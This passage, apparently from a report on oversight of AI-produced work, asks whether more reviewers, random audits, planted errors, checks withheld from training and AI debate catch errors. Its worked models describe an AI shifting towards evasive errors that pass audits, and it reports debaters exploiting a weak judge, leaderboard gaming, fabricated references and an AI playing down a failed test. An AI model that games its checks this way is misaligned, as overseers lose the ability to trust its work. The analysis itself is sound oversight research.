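An author who keeps resubmitting a flawed paper relies mostly on luck, and a panel makes a lucky acceptance much less likely. In the earlier example, a single referee missed the flaw 20% of the time, so five attempts gave the author a 67% chance of success. If three referees must all approve the paper, the chance falls to 0.8% per attempt and 4% over five.

Requiring three referees to all agree makes acceptance a much better sign that a paper is sound. When authors can make up to five attempts, each with a single referee, 41% of accepted papers are flawed. With three referees, 7.5% are. But only 49% of sound papers are then accepted, compared with 97%, and the journals need about five times as many referee reports per paper if all three referees report on every attempt. A journal already short of referees may find that too many.

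If every referee misses the kind of flaw a paper has, a panel makes no difference, and the paper passes on the first of the five attempts. A panel's effect falls between these cases when the author revises the paper after each rejection. In the example where each set of reports helped the author hide the remaining faults, 93% of flawed papers eventually got past a single referee. A panel of three reduces that to 38%, unless the author learns to hide faults faster from three sets of reports than from one.

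### When two people check the same thing

People may not work as hard on a panel as they do alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment on automation bias with 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. They flew a simple simulator with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

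On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. In a separate experiment in the report, students with the aid missed 2.44 of six such events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the aid itself caused most of the misses that a partner might have caught.

Training helped crews more than a partner did, but only in resisting wrong instructions. Crews whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. The training didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. An editor who has heard about automation bias might similarly check the claims in an AI draft more carefully but be no better at noticing omissions.

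The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems and couldn't press the response buttons. This setup fairly imitates a busy co-pilot, but it is a weak test of what a second person could do without other tasks.

A more general reason that pairs do worse than expected is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their findings combined, a pair did no better than one person. When people sharing the job expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs then did better than one person. This suggests that people made less effort less because they shared the task than because nobody would know who had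 missed what.

Hospitals have the most experience with double checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. In some sessions one nurse checked each medicine, and in others two nurses checked it separately.

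| Nurses | One check caught | Two checks caught | Two checks would catch if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The last column is calculated from the single-check results. Experienced nurses came close to it, so most of their misses were probably due to chance. Early-career nurses did slightly worse with a second check, though the drop was small enough to be chance. The trial found social loafing, mostly among these nurses, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A junior reviewer may similarly assume that a senior colleague will catch whatever they miss. The second check added about five minutes for each set of medicines, and the trial didn't test what one nurse would have caught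 with that extra time.

Nurses on real wards seldom double-check independently. Observers in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but the nurses checked independently in only 36 cases. Nearly all the other checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, although each took an average of 6.4 minutes. Where double checks were optional, errors were less common among the doses that nurses chose to double-check. That could be because nurses take a check more seriously when they choose to ask for it, or because those doses differed in other ways.

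Reviews of the research are also discouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) found 13 studies, only three of good quality, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. However, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses detected more errors than one in a simulation. A classic hospital study, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, though its authors doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

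McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, which provides the evidence closest to editing. Four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search, and the rest concerned aviation and chemical manufacturing. Two people did no better than one in any of the nine. Most of the studies were only of fair quality, so they don't prove that a second proofreader is useless, but they give little reason to expect three reviewers to reduce misses from 30% to 2.7%.

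How two reviewers work together seems to matter. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested 198 participants and found that pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they collaborated. Many editorial workflows resemble the collaborative and primed checks more than the independent ones. On a typical code project, for instance, the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the change.

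All these experiments used errors that researchers had planted or that people had made by accident. No AI had learned which errors the checkers missed, so the results probably overstate what a second reviewer would catch in the work of an AI that has adapted to review.

### More referees, fewer readers

AI can make it easier to recruit reviewers by making it easier to write a report without reading the paper. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, works out the consequences in a mathematical model of a journal. A person who receives an invitation to referee can decline it, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Their payoffs are

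$$\text{decline: } 0 \qquad \text{read: } R + \psi - c \qquad \text{AI report: } R + \gamma\psi$$

*R* is the bother of accepting, expressed as a negative number, ψ is the reward for appearing to have done a good job, and *c* is the effort of reading, which is lower for more conscientious people. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how convincing an AI-written report looks to the editor.

When γ is low, nobody agrees to review a paper without intending to read it, because an unconvincing AI report isn't worth the effort. An AI report becomes worthwhile when γ reaches −*R*/ψ. In Hakobyan's main example *R* is −0.08 and ψ is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.32. Once γ reaches it, the conscientious referees still read the paper, but everyone who used to decline now accepts without reading, so the share of referees who read falls from 100% to 12.5%. If an editor picked three referees at random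 from this pool, there would be a 67% chance that none of them had read the paper. As γ rises further, some of the conscientious referees stop reading too.

In the model, inviting more referees still gives the editor somewhat better information, but each extra referee adds less. A larger panel also encourages authors to polish their papers, because the average score becomes less random and a given amount of polish is more likely to decide whether a paper gets in. As the number of referees rises from 1 to 20, the amount of polishing in the example roughly quadruples, but authors as a group gain nothing because the journal accepts the same share of papers. Hakobyan recommends that editors screen for AI-written reports and compensate authors for the resulting extra polishing by accepting more papers. No combination of screening, acceptance rate and number of referees restores the quality of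 selection that the editor had before. Restoring it would require measures the model doesn't include, such as paying referees or enforcing a ban on AI reports.

The sudden collapse depends on strong assumptions. Everyone in the model is equally willing to submit a report on a paper they haven't read, so they all start at the same moment. Real people differ in honesty, so the change would be more gradual. At ICLR 2026, a detector found that about a fifth of the reviews appeared to be entirely AI-written, far below the model's seven in eight. The model also treats an AI-written report as pure noise, which is hard to defend for the AI systems of late 2026. Hakobyan chose the parameters for illustration, but the warning doesn't depend on them. A journal that counts reports could conclude that its shortage of referees is over even though the number of people reading its papers hasn't changed.

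### A ranking with millions of votes

Public chatbot rankings are the closest thing to a review panel of unlimited size. On Chatbot Arena, users see two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. The votes record preferences, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors voters miss, but they can show which problems disappear as the number of voters grows.

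Random error in reviewers' votes can raise a model's published score if the company tests several versions and reports only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, for letting companies do this privately. The paper analysed about two million of these comparisons. Some of its authors had submitted their own models to the site, and they tested it by entering identical copies of one model. According to the site's operator, two such copies scored 1,069 and 1,054. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 15 points without improving the model.

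Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but the advantage comes from picking the highest of several scores that differ by chance. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out, correctly, that the gain disappears as new votes come in after the choice, because a version's luck with earlier voters doesn't carry over to new ones. Adding judges is therefore a good remedy for gains due to chance, as it is with repeated submissions.

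Adding reviewers does not correct for a taste that most of them share. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons. The entry ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd, according to a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard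 tests* (2025).

Another million votes from the same public would have measured the experimental version's popularity more precisely, but there is no reason to think they would have lowered its score. The fall of 30 places shows how far a developer can raise a model's standing with a very large panel by adapting it to what the panel likes. It doesn't show that the experimental version made more mistakes, since nobody seems to have compared the two versions' accuracy.

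Companies can also use the votes to train their models. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a company testing an unreleased model receives a sample of up to 20% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much such data helps by training a model on different mixtures. When the share of data from the site rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI model judges that test, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result is still a reason for caution, because a larger panel produces more training data as well as more precise scores.

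The operator responded mostly by changing what it measured and what it allowed companies to enter. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced "style control" in August 2024, before the Llama 4 episode. This method estimates how much an answer's length and formatting affect the vote and removes that effect from the score. With no additional votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The method works only for features that someone has thought of and can count. The original version counted words, headings, bold text and list items, so a model could still have gained from emoticons or a flattering tone.

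After the Llama 4 episode, Arena tightened its rules on entries. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies must confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it isn't. This prevents a company from ranking one model and releasing another, but the company can still release a model tuned to please voters. To deal with lucky scores, Arena (2026) labels a score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended further measures, including publishing every private result and setting a limit of perhaps three versions at a time.

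### When more people help

An organisation can test whether its reviewers' misses are mostly independent or mostly shared before it hires more reviewers. Two current reviewers separately check the same set of drafts, which contain known errors. If each misses 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, about 9% of the errors will get past both. If each misses 30% but a fifth of all the errors are ones neither can spot, about 21% will get past both. The test has to use recent errors, because an AI that has adapted may no longer make the kinds of errors found in an older set.

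If reviewers miss errors mostly by chance, a second reviewer is worth paying for, provided the two work separately and each expects feedback on how they did. If reviewers find the missed errors when given more time, the organisation needs more review hours per draft, which it can provide as long as its staff grows at least as fast as the workload.

If reviewers mostly miss the same errors, an added reviewer has to see something the others can't. Suppose that, after the AI system adapts, editors who read only the finished story can't detect 80% of a news desk's errors. An additional editor who also reads the reporter's notes might catch half of those errors and 87.5% of the rest. That editor alone would miss 42.5% of all errors, while any number of editors without the notes would miss at least 80%.

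## Audits, withheld checks and AI assistance for reviewers

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many errors can audit a sample of drafts and penalise the errors it finds, which makes errors less rewarding for whoever produces them. It can also keep some checks out of the AI's training so that the AI doesn't adapt to them, and it can use AI to point out faults that reviewers would otherwise overlook.

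### How much auditing makes errors unprofitable

An audit is a slower, deeper check of a sample of drafts, separate from ordinary review. Suppose an AI can't get a particular draft right, and can either submit a convincing error or admit that it is not sure. An error that nobody detects earns 1, a detected error costs *L*, and an honest "not sure" earns *h*. If auditors check a share *a* of drafts and detect an error in a checked draft with probability *d*, the error loses *L* with probability *ad* and earns 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 1 − *ad*(1 + *L*), which is less than *h* when

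$$a\,d > \frac{1-h}{1+L}$$

With *h* = 0.5 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 5%. Auditing 10% of drafts is enough if auditors catch 80% of the errors in them, because 8% of all errors then lead to a penalty. If the AI adapts and auditors catch only 30% of its new errors, only 3% lead to a penalty, and making errors is worthwhile for the AI again. Auditors would have to check 17% of drafts to prevent this. If they caught fewer than 5% of the adapted errors, even auditing every draft would not be enough.

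These figures assume that ordinary reviewers catch nothing. If reviewers approve a share *m* of errors and a rejected draft earns zero, the threshold falls to (1 − *h*/*m*)/(1 + *L*). Reviewers at the imaginary news desk approve 70% of buried errors, so the threshold for those is 2.9%. They approve only 10% of visible errors, so an AI wouldn't benefit from making those even without audits. As an AI shifts towards errors that reviewers are more likely to miss, the threshold rises back towards 5%, and the desk has to rely more on its auditors.

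The inequality also assumes that the draft is certain to be wrong. A doubtful draft might be right and earn 1 anyway, so the share of errors auditors must catch to deter it is 5% divided by its chance of being wrong. Auditors who catch 8% of all errors deter only drafts that are more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. To make an AI say "not sure" whenever a draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, they would have to catch half of all errors, or the penalty would have to be much larger.

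Auditors may prefer to choose which drafts they check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test, then agreed that this was inefficient and proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do worst, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. This is sensible as long as the errors are where the experts expect them. But an AI that adapts to such checks will make its remaining errors in ordinary-looking drafts, so auditors should also check a random sample in which every draft is equally likely to be chosen.

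### Inspection games

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the simplest version, in which a person gains *g* by breaking a rule and loses *p* if an inspector comes. The person expects to lose by breaking the rule when the inspection rate exceeds *g*/*p*. In the example above, an undetected error earns 0.5 more than honesty, and detection takes away 10 (the 1 the error would have earned plus the penalty of 9), so the threshold is again 5%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) allows for inspectors who miss some violations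 by dividing the required inspection rate by the probability of detection.

Harsher penalties don't reduce the error rate in these games, because the inspector also responds to incentives. Suppose an audit takes an hour and catching an error saves 20 hours. If auditors decide each day whether auditing is worthwhile, they stop when fewer than 5% of drafts are wrong, and the drafter then gains from errors again. At equilibrium, the error rate equals the time an audit takes divided by the time a catch saves. A harsher penalty only lets the auditors check less often. This resembles Lijo's constant escape rate, where a reviewer stops checking once the remaining errors aren't worth the effort.

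Auditors can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who announces the probability of an inspection and uses a verifiable random device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide each time whether to inspect. The other player then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. An editor could do the same by having software randomly choose which drafts to audit and not letting anyone cancel an audit because the last hundred found no errors.

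In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the other player can count them. With one audit for two drafts and a penalty nine times the gain from an error, the auditor's best plan is to check the first draft one time in eleven. Once the first draft has been checked, the author knows that nobody will check the second and can safely submit an error. An auditor who instead checked each draft independently with a probability just above 10% would deter errors in both, and would do only about a fifth of an audit on average. But about one time in a hundred both drafts would need an audit, so the auditor must have time for two.

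Ishikawa and Fontanari replace calculating players with people who copy whoever is doing better, which is closer to how a trained model changes. In large populations, violations and inspections rise and fall in cycles. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and high penalties make it more likely that violations disappear. But when inspectors are very scarce, the penalty makes no difference. If violations are also rare at the start, inspections die out first and violations take over. Because players can only copy one another, a strategy that has died out never returns. An AI in training, however, may rediscover an old trick, so a long period without errors does not make it safe to stop auditing.

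### What a penalty means

For a trained model, a penalty is a number that developers subtract from a draft's reward. It makes similar drafts less likely later, whether or not the model can anticipate an audit, but only if somebody uses the audit's findings in training. A newsroom that rents its model can correct the errors its auditors find, but the corrections don't make the model less likely to repeat them. Even with feedback, learning may be slow. If 100 of the news desk's drafts are wrong each day, and auditors check 10% of those and catch 80% of the errors in the drafts they check, the model receives only eight penalties a day.

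For a person who submits AI-written work, the penalty is a loss of reputation or access, such as arXiv's one-year suspension for invented references. People can respond to the announcement of a penalty before anyone has suffered it. But the penalty is limited by what the person has to lose. Someone who can easily open a new account has an *L* close to zero, so with *h* = 0.5 the threshold is 50%. Auditors who catch 80% of errors would have to check 62.5% of such a person's drafts, and auditors who catch 30% would fall short even if they checked every draft. Penalties therefore deter people with established names most easily.

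Auditors sometimes condemn sound work, so very large penalties can deter honest authors from submitting anything. If auditors check 10% of drafts and wrongly condemn 5% of the sound ones they check, a sound draft earns 0.95 on average when the penalty *L* is 9. When *L* is 99, it earns only 0.5, no more than saying "not sure". Raising the reward for honesty, *h*, to 0.8 is a gentler change that lowers the original threshold from 5% to 2%, but it also encourages an AI to give up on drafts it could have got right.

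### Checks that never enter training

A model that learns from audit penalties can adapt to the auditors just as it adapts to reviewers. Suppose auditors catch 90% of ordinary errors but only 30% of evasive ones, which make up a sixth of all errors, so they catch 80% overall. They audit a tenth of drafts, and the penalty for a detected error is again 9. The average reward is then 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.7 for an evasive one. If each round of training scales each kind's share of the errors in proportion to its average reward, the odds that an error is evasive rise sevenfold per round.

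| | Evasive share of errors | Auditors catch | Audit rate × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 17% | 80% | 8.0% |
| After one round | 58% | 55% | 5.5% |
| After two rounds | 91% | 36% | 3.6% |

The average catch rate was above the 5% threshold at first, but evasive errors increased the AI's expected reward from the beginning because auditors caught only 3% of them. To deter all errors, the catch rate has to exceed the threshold for every kind of error the AI can make. The penalty deters most errors, but it also speeds up the shift towards evasive ones. Without it, training the model to copy whatever passed this light audit would raise the odds that an error was evasive by only about 7% a round.

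An organisation therefore needs at least one check whose results it never uses to train the model. The news desk might phone everyone quoted in 20 randomly chosen stories a week and give the results only to its editors. The AI has had no chance to adapt to these calls, because they have never affected its training. If ordinary audits find fewer errors each month but the calls find as many as before, the AI has probably learned to pass the audits.

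The desk also has to keep the results out of less obvious forms of training. If developers test many versions on the withheld check and release the one that does best, or keep adjusting a rejected version until it passes, they are selecting for versions that pass it. They should record how many versions they have tested and replace a check once they have used it often. They can then add the retired check to the training data.

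Lijo uses an independent audit to test whether an AI tool saves time overall. The auditor examines finished work without knowing whether AI helped to produce it. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task gives the break-even time per error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

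The audit must be able to find the errors that matter. The 352 clean audits in Lijo's example put a model's error rate below 0.85% only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch 30%, the upper limit rises to about 2.8%.

### Planted errors

An editor can also estimate the miss rate by planting known errors in the review queue, a method called seeding. Airport security uses a version of this in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers approve 22 of 100 seeded errors, their estimated miss rate is 22%, give or take about eight percentage points. The editor can then estimate how many real errors they missed. If they caught 78 real errors, there were probably about 100 in total, so they missed about 22.

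Seeding should also help keep reviewers attentive, because it makes errors more common. Suppose a desk reviews 1,000 drafts a day, of which 20 are wrong, and adds 90 with seeded errors. If its reviewers behaved like Fleck and Mitroff's searchers who couldn't correct their answers, their miss rate would fall from 31% to 19%. They would miss about four real errors a day instead of six, but would have 9% more drafts to review. The desk could also tell reviewers immediately when they miss a seeded error, which is the kind of feedback that Shaw and Nave tested.

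Reviewers would still approve about 17 of the 90 seeded drafts each day, so software has to withdraw every seeded draft before publication, whatever the verdict. The desk must also keep reviewers' verdicts on these drafts out of training, or the AI will learn from planted errors that reviewers approved.

The estimate goes badly wrong when the seeded errors are unlike the real ones. Suppose the news desk prepares its seeds before the AI adapts, with 80 visible errors for every 20 buried ones, and the AI then spends two rounds copying approved drafts. If the AI can't get the 100 wrong drafts right, reviewers catch 35 real errors a day and miss 65. They still catch 78% of the seeds, so the editor estimates that there were 45 real errors and only ten escaped, and may be more confident than they would have been without the seeding programme.

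The desk can reduce this problem by basing new seeds on errors that recent audits and withheld checks have found, and reporting the miss rate separately for each kind of error. But it can't seed a kind of error that nobody has discovered. A low miss rate on seeded errors is therefore evidence that reviewers are paying attention, but only weak evidence that few real errors are getting through.

### AI critics and debates

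Audits and seeding don't help a reviewer recognise an error in the draft under review. An AI assistant might help by looking up a source or arguing that a passage is wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a formal version called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or weaker AI judges between them. Saunders and colleagues proposed self-critique in 2022.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier research on debate and reports mixed early results. In 2022 experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts to which they had limited access. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, debates did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the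 judge and debaters had the same information.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that people checked facts in AI-written text more accurately with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. An editor's assistant should therefore probably show the passage from the reporter's notes and leave the conclusion to the editor. Jain and colleagues also got better results by combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence than by using either alone.

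*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested help from the same model whose answers people were judging. In the first study, 192 people judged answers from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. They were told that it was usually but not always correct. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. A review team that cares mostly about missed errors might still accept that trade-off. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Research guidance from GPT-4 gave no overall advantage.

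Carro and colleagues ran the most recent large test on people, collecting 507 judgments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One human judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
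| One human judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several human judges, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate therefore helped people, while a single adviser did not, but a lone judge was still wrong in 42% of cases after a debate. Guessing would have been wrong in about 50%, because each question had only two answers. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Weaker AI judges gained less reliably than people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could have been due to chance.

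Other work is more favourable to AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were 70.1% accurate on claims about COVID-19. AI judges did about as well by default and reached 78.5% when researchers gave them human-like personas and told the debaters about those personas. The subjects, models and instructions differed from Carro's, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that an organisation should test an AI judge on its own drafts before using one in place of people.

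### When the AI knows more than the reviewer

A single AI adviser can become more dangerous as the gap between its ability and the reviewer's grows. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. Because each adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, agreeing more often made the judges less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful study from 2022, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy helps less as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model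 doesn't. A review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues also cite, similarly found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Debate seems to need debaters who are better than the judge at classifying the answers, since it helped only under that condition in a 2026 study that Carro and colleagues cite. The two debaters also have to disagree about the point that matters. In Carro's experiment, the researchers always assigned one debater to argue for the truth. A news desk doesn't know the truth in advance, so its AI critic would have to find the invented source before it could argue about it. A critic built on the same model as the writer might overlook the same things.

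None of these human experiments trained the AI on the judges' decisions. Two studies from 2026, both described by Carro and colleagues, come closer to testing an AI that adapts. In one, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that trains on an AI's feedback. Debate may therefore slow harmful adaptation without ending it, but there is no comparable result with human judges.

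### AI reviewers of scientific papers

An AI can also write a full review. The most detailed comparison with human referees is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models, which could read the submitted manuscripts, data files and code.

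| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the top-rated referee on the combined measure, though a smaller share of its criticisms were correct. The other two models did not differ significantly from that referee. The researchers limited each AI to five criticisms, while human referees wrote about nine on average and could include trivial ones. All three models date from around the end of 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

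These percentages describe the criticisms that reviewers made, so they don't show what share of a paper's faults reviewers missed. All the papers had been published, so the study can't show how well AI reviewers would recognise work that a journal should reject. The overlap between reviewers gives some indirect evidence of how much they miss. One human referee raised only 26% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer raised 27%. If referees found faults independently, this overlap would mean that each found roughly a quarter of the faults that referees can find. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct.

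Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore looks useful, but adding three is less useful than it sounds because they tend to notice the same things. Three independent reviewers who each covered 27% of a referee's criticisms would cover 61% together, but the three AI reviewers covered 46%. Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, against 3% of the pairs from two humans. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the AI reviewers' lists were shorter. For example, two identical lists of four different criticisms match in 25% of pairs, while two identical lists of nine match in 11%.

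According to the scientists' comments, AI reviewers were good at checking statistics and reading the submitted code, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do. They were weaker on the customs of a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that collaborations in that field normally keep internal. The AI reviewers also reported information as missing when the paper contained it. In all, Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses. An editor who used an AI reviewer would have to spend some of the available reviewing hours dismissing criticisms like these.

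Kim and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 submissions to its main track. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a second model looked for problems in those reviews, and the pilot's organisers read every review it flagged. The second model didn't receive the papers, so it could notice a careless or badly written review but couldn't check a confident claim against the paper. The organisers could have estimated how much it missed by also reading a random sample of the unflagged reviews.

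Authors can now also adapt to AI reviewers, a weakness that Ananya (2026) reports on for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Even an honest author can do this by using the journal's AI reviewer before submission and revising until it finds no more problems. Kim and colleagues have released a tool for getting such feedback. Much of the revision will remove real faults and improve the paper, but the journal's own copy of the reviewer will then find little, and a clean report from it will no longer be good evidence that the paper is sound. A journal would learn more from a reviewer that authors can't consult in advance, which is also the reason to keep some checks out of training.

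### Human decision points in social science

People may do more good by controlling a few important decisions than by reading every finished draft. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this in 280 runs of an AI system that produces social science papers. In one version, AI agents chose the question, wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper without interruption. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the research design and publication. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

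In the main experiment, 72 of 100 uninterrupted runs had a critical failure, compared with 16 of 100 runs with the controls. Fabrications, such as invented references, were the main fault in 21 of the uninterrupted runs and three of the runs with the controls. The difference was largest for a set of Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, which few published papers have used.

The 16% failure rate depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted refusals. If the researcher declined to approve a flawed study for publication, the run counted as a success, because the flawed claim had gone no further. The uninterrupted version had no way to refuse. Expert judges found the research design credible in only 65 of the 100 controlled runs, yet just 16 counted as failures, so the researcher had presumably stopped many of the runs without a credible design. This is the right way to count errors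 that escape review. To compare how many sound papers each version produced, it is fairer to use at most 65 for the controlled version and 28 for the uninterrupted one.

Another 80 runs separated the human decisions from the fixed programs.

| Failure rate | With human decisions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| AI writes its own code for the data | 45% | 70% |

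Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the top row compares four failures with seven. Both controls appear to help, but the experiment is too small to show how much of the improvement came from people. It also doesn't record how long the researcher spent on each decision, or how many sound studies the researcher refused.

The model stayed the same throughout the experiment and revised drafts only within a run, so the experiment shows what human decisions can do against an AI that hasn't learned from them. One case suggests that a fixed statistical test might still help reviewers if the AI did adapt. The AI proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The test showed that the two groups had been diverging before the scheme began, which made the comparison invalid. The AI played this down in early drafts, but later rounds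 of review treated it as a serious defect, and the researcher refused to publish. If a developer trained the model on such decisions, it might get better at explaining the problem away, but the researcher would still have the test result.
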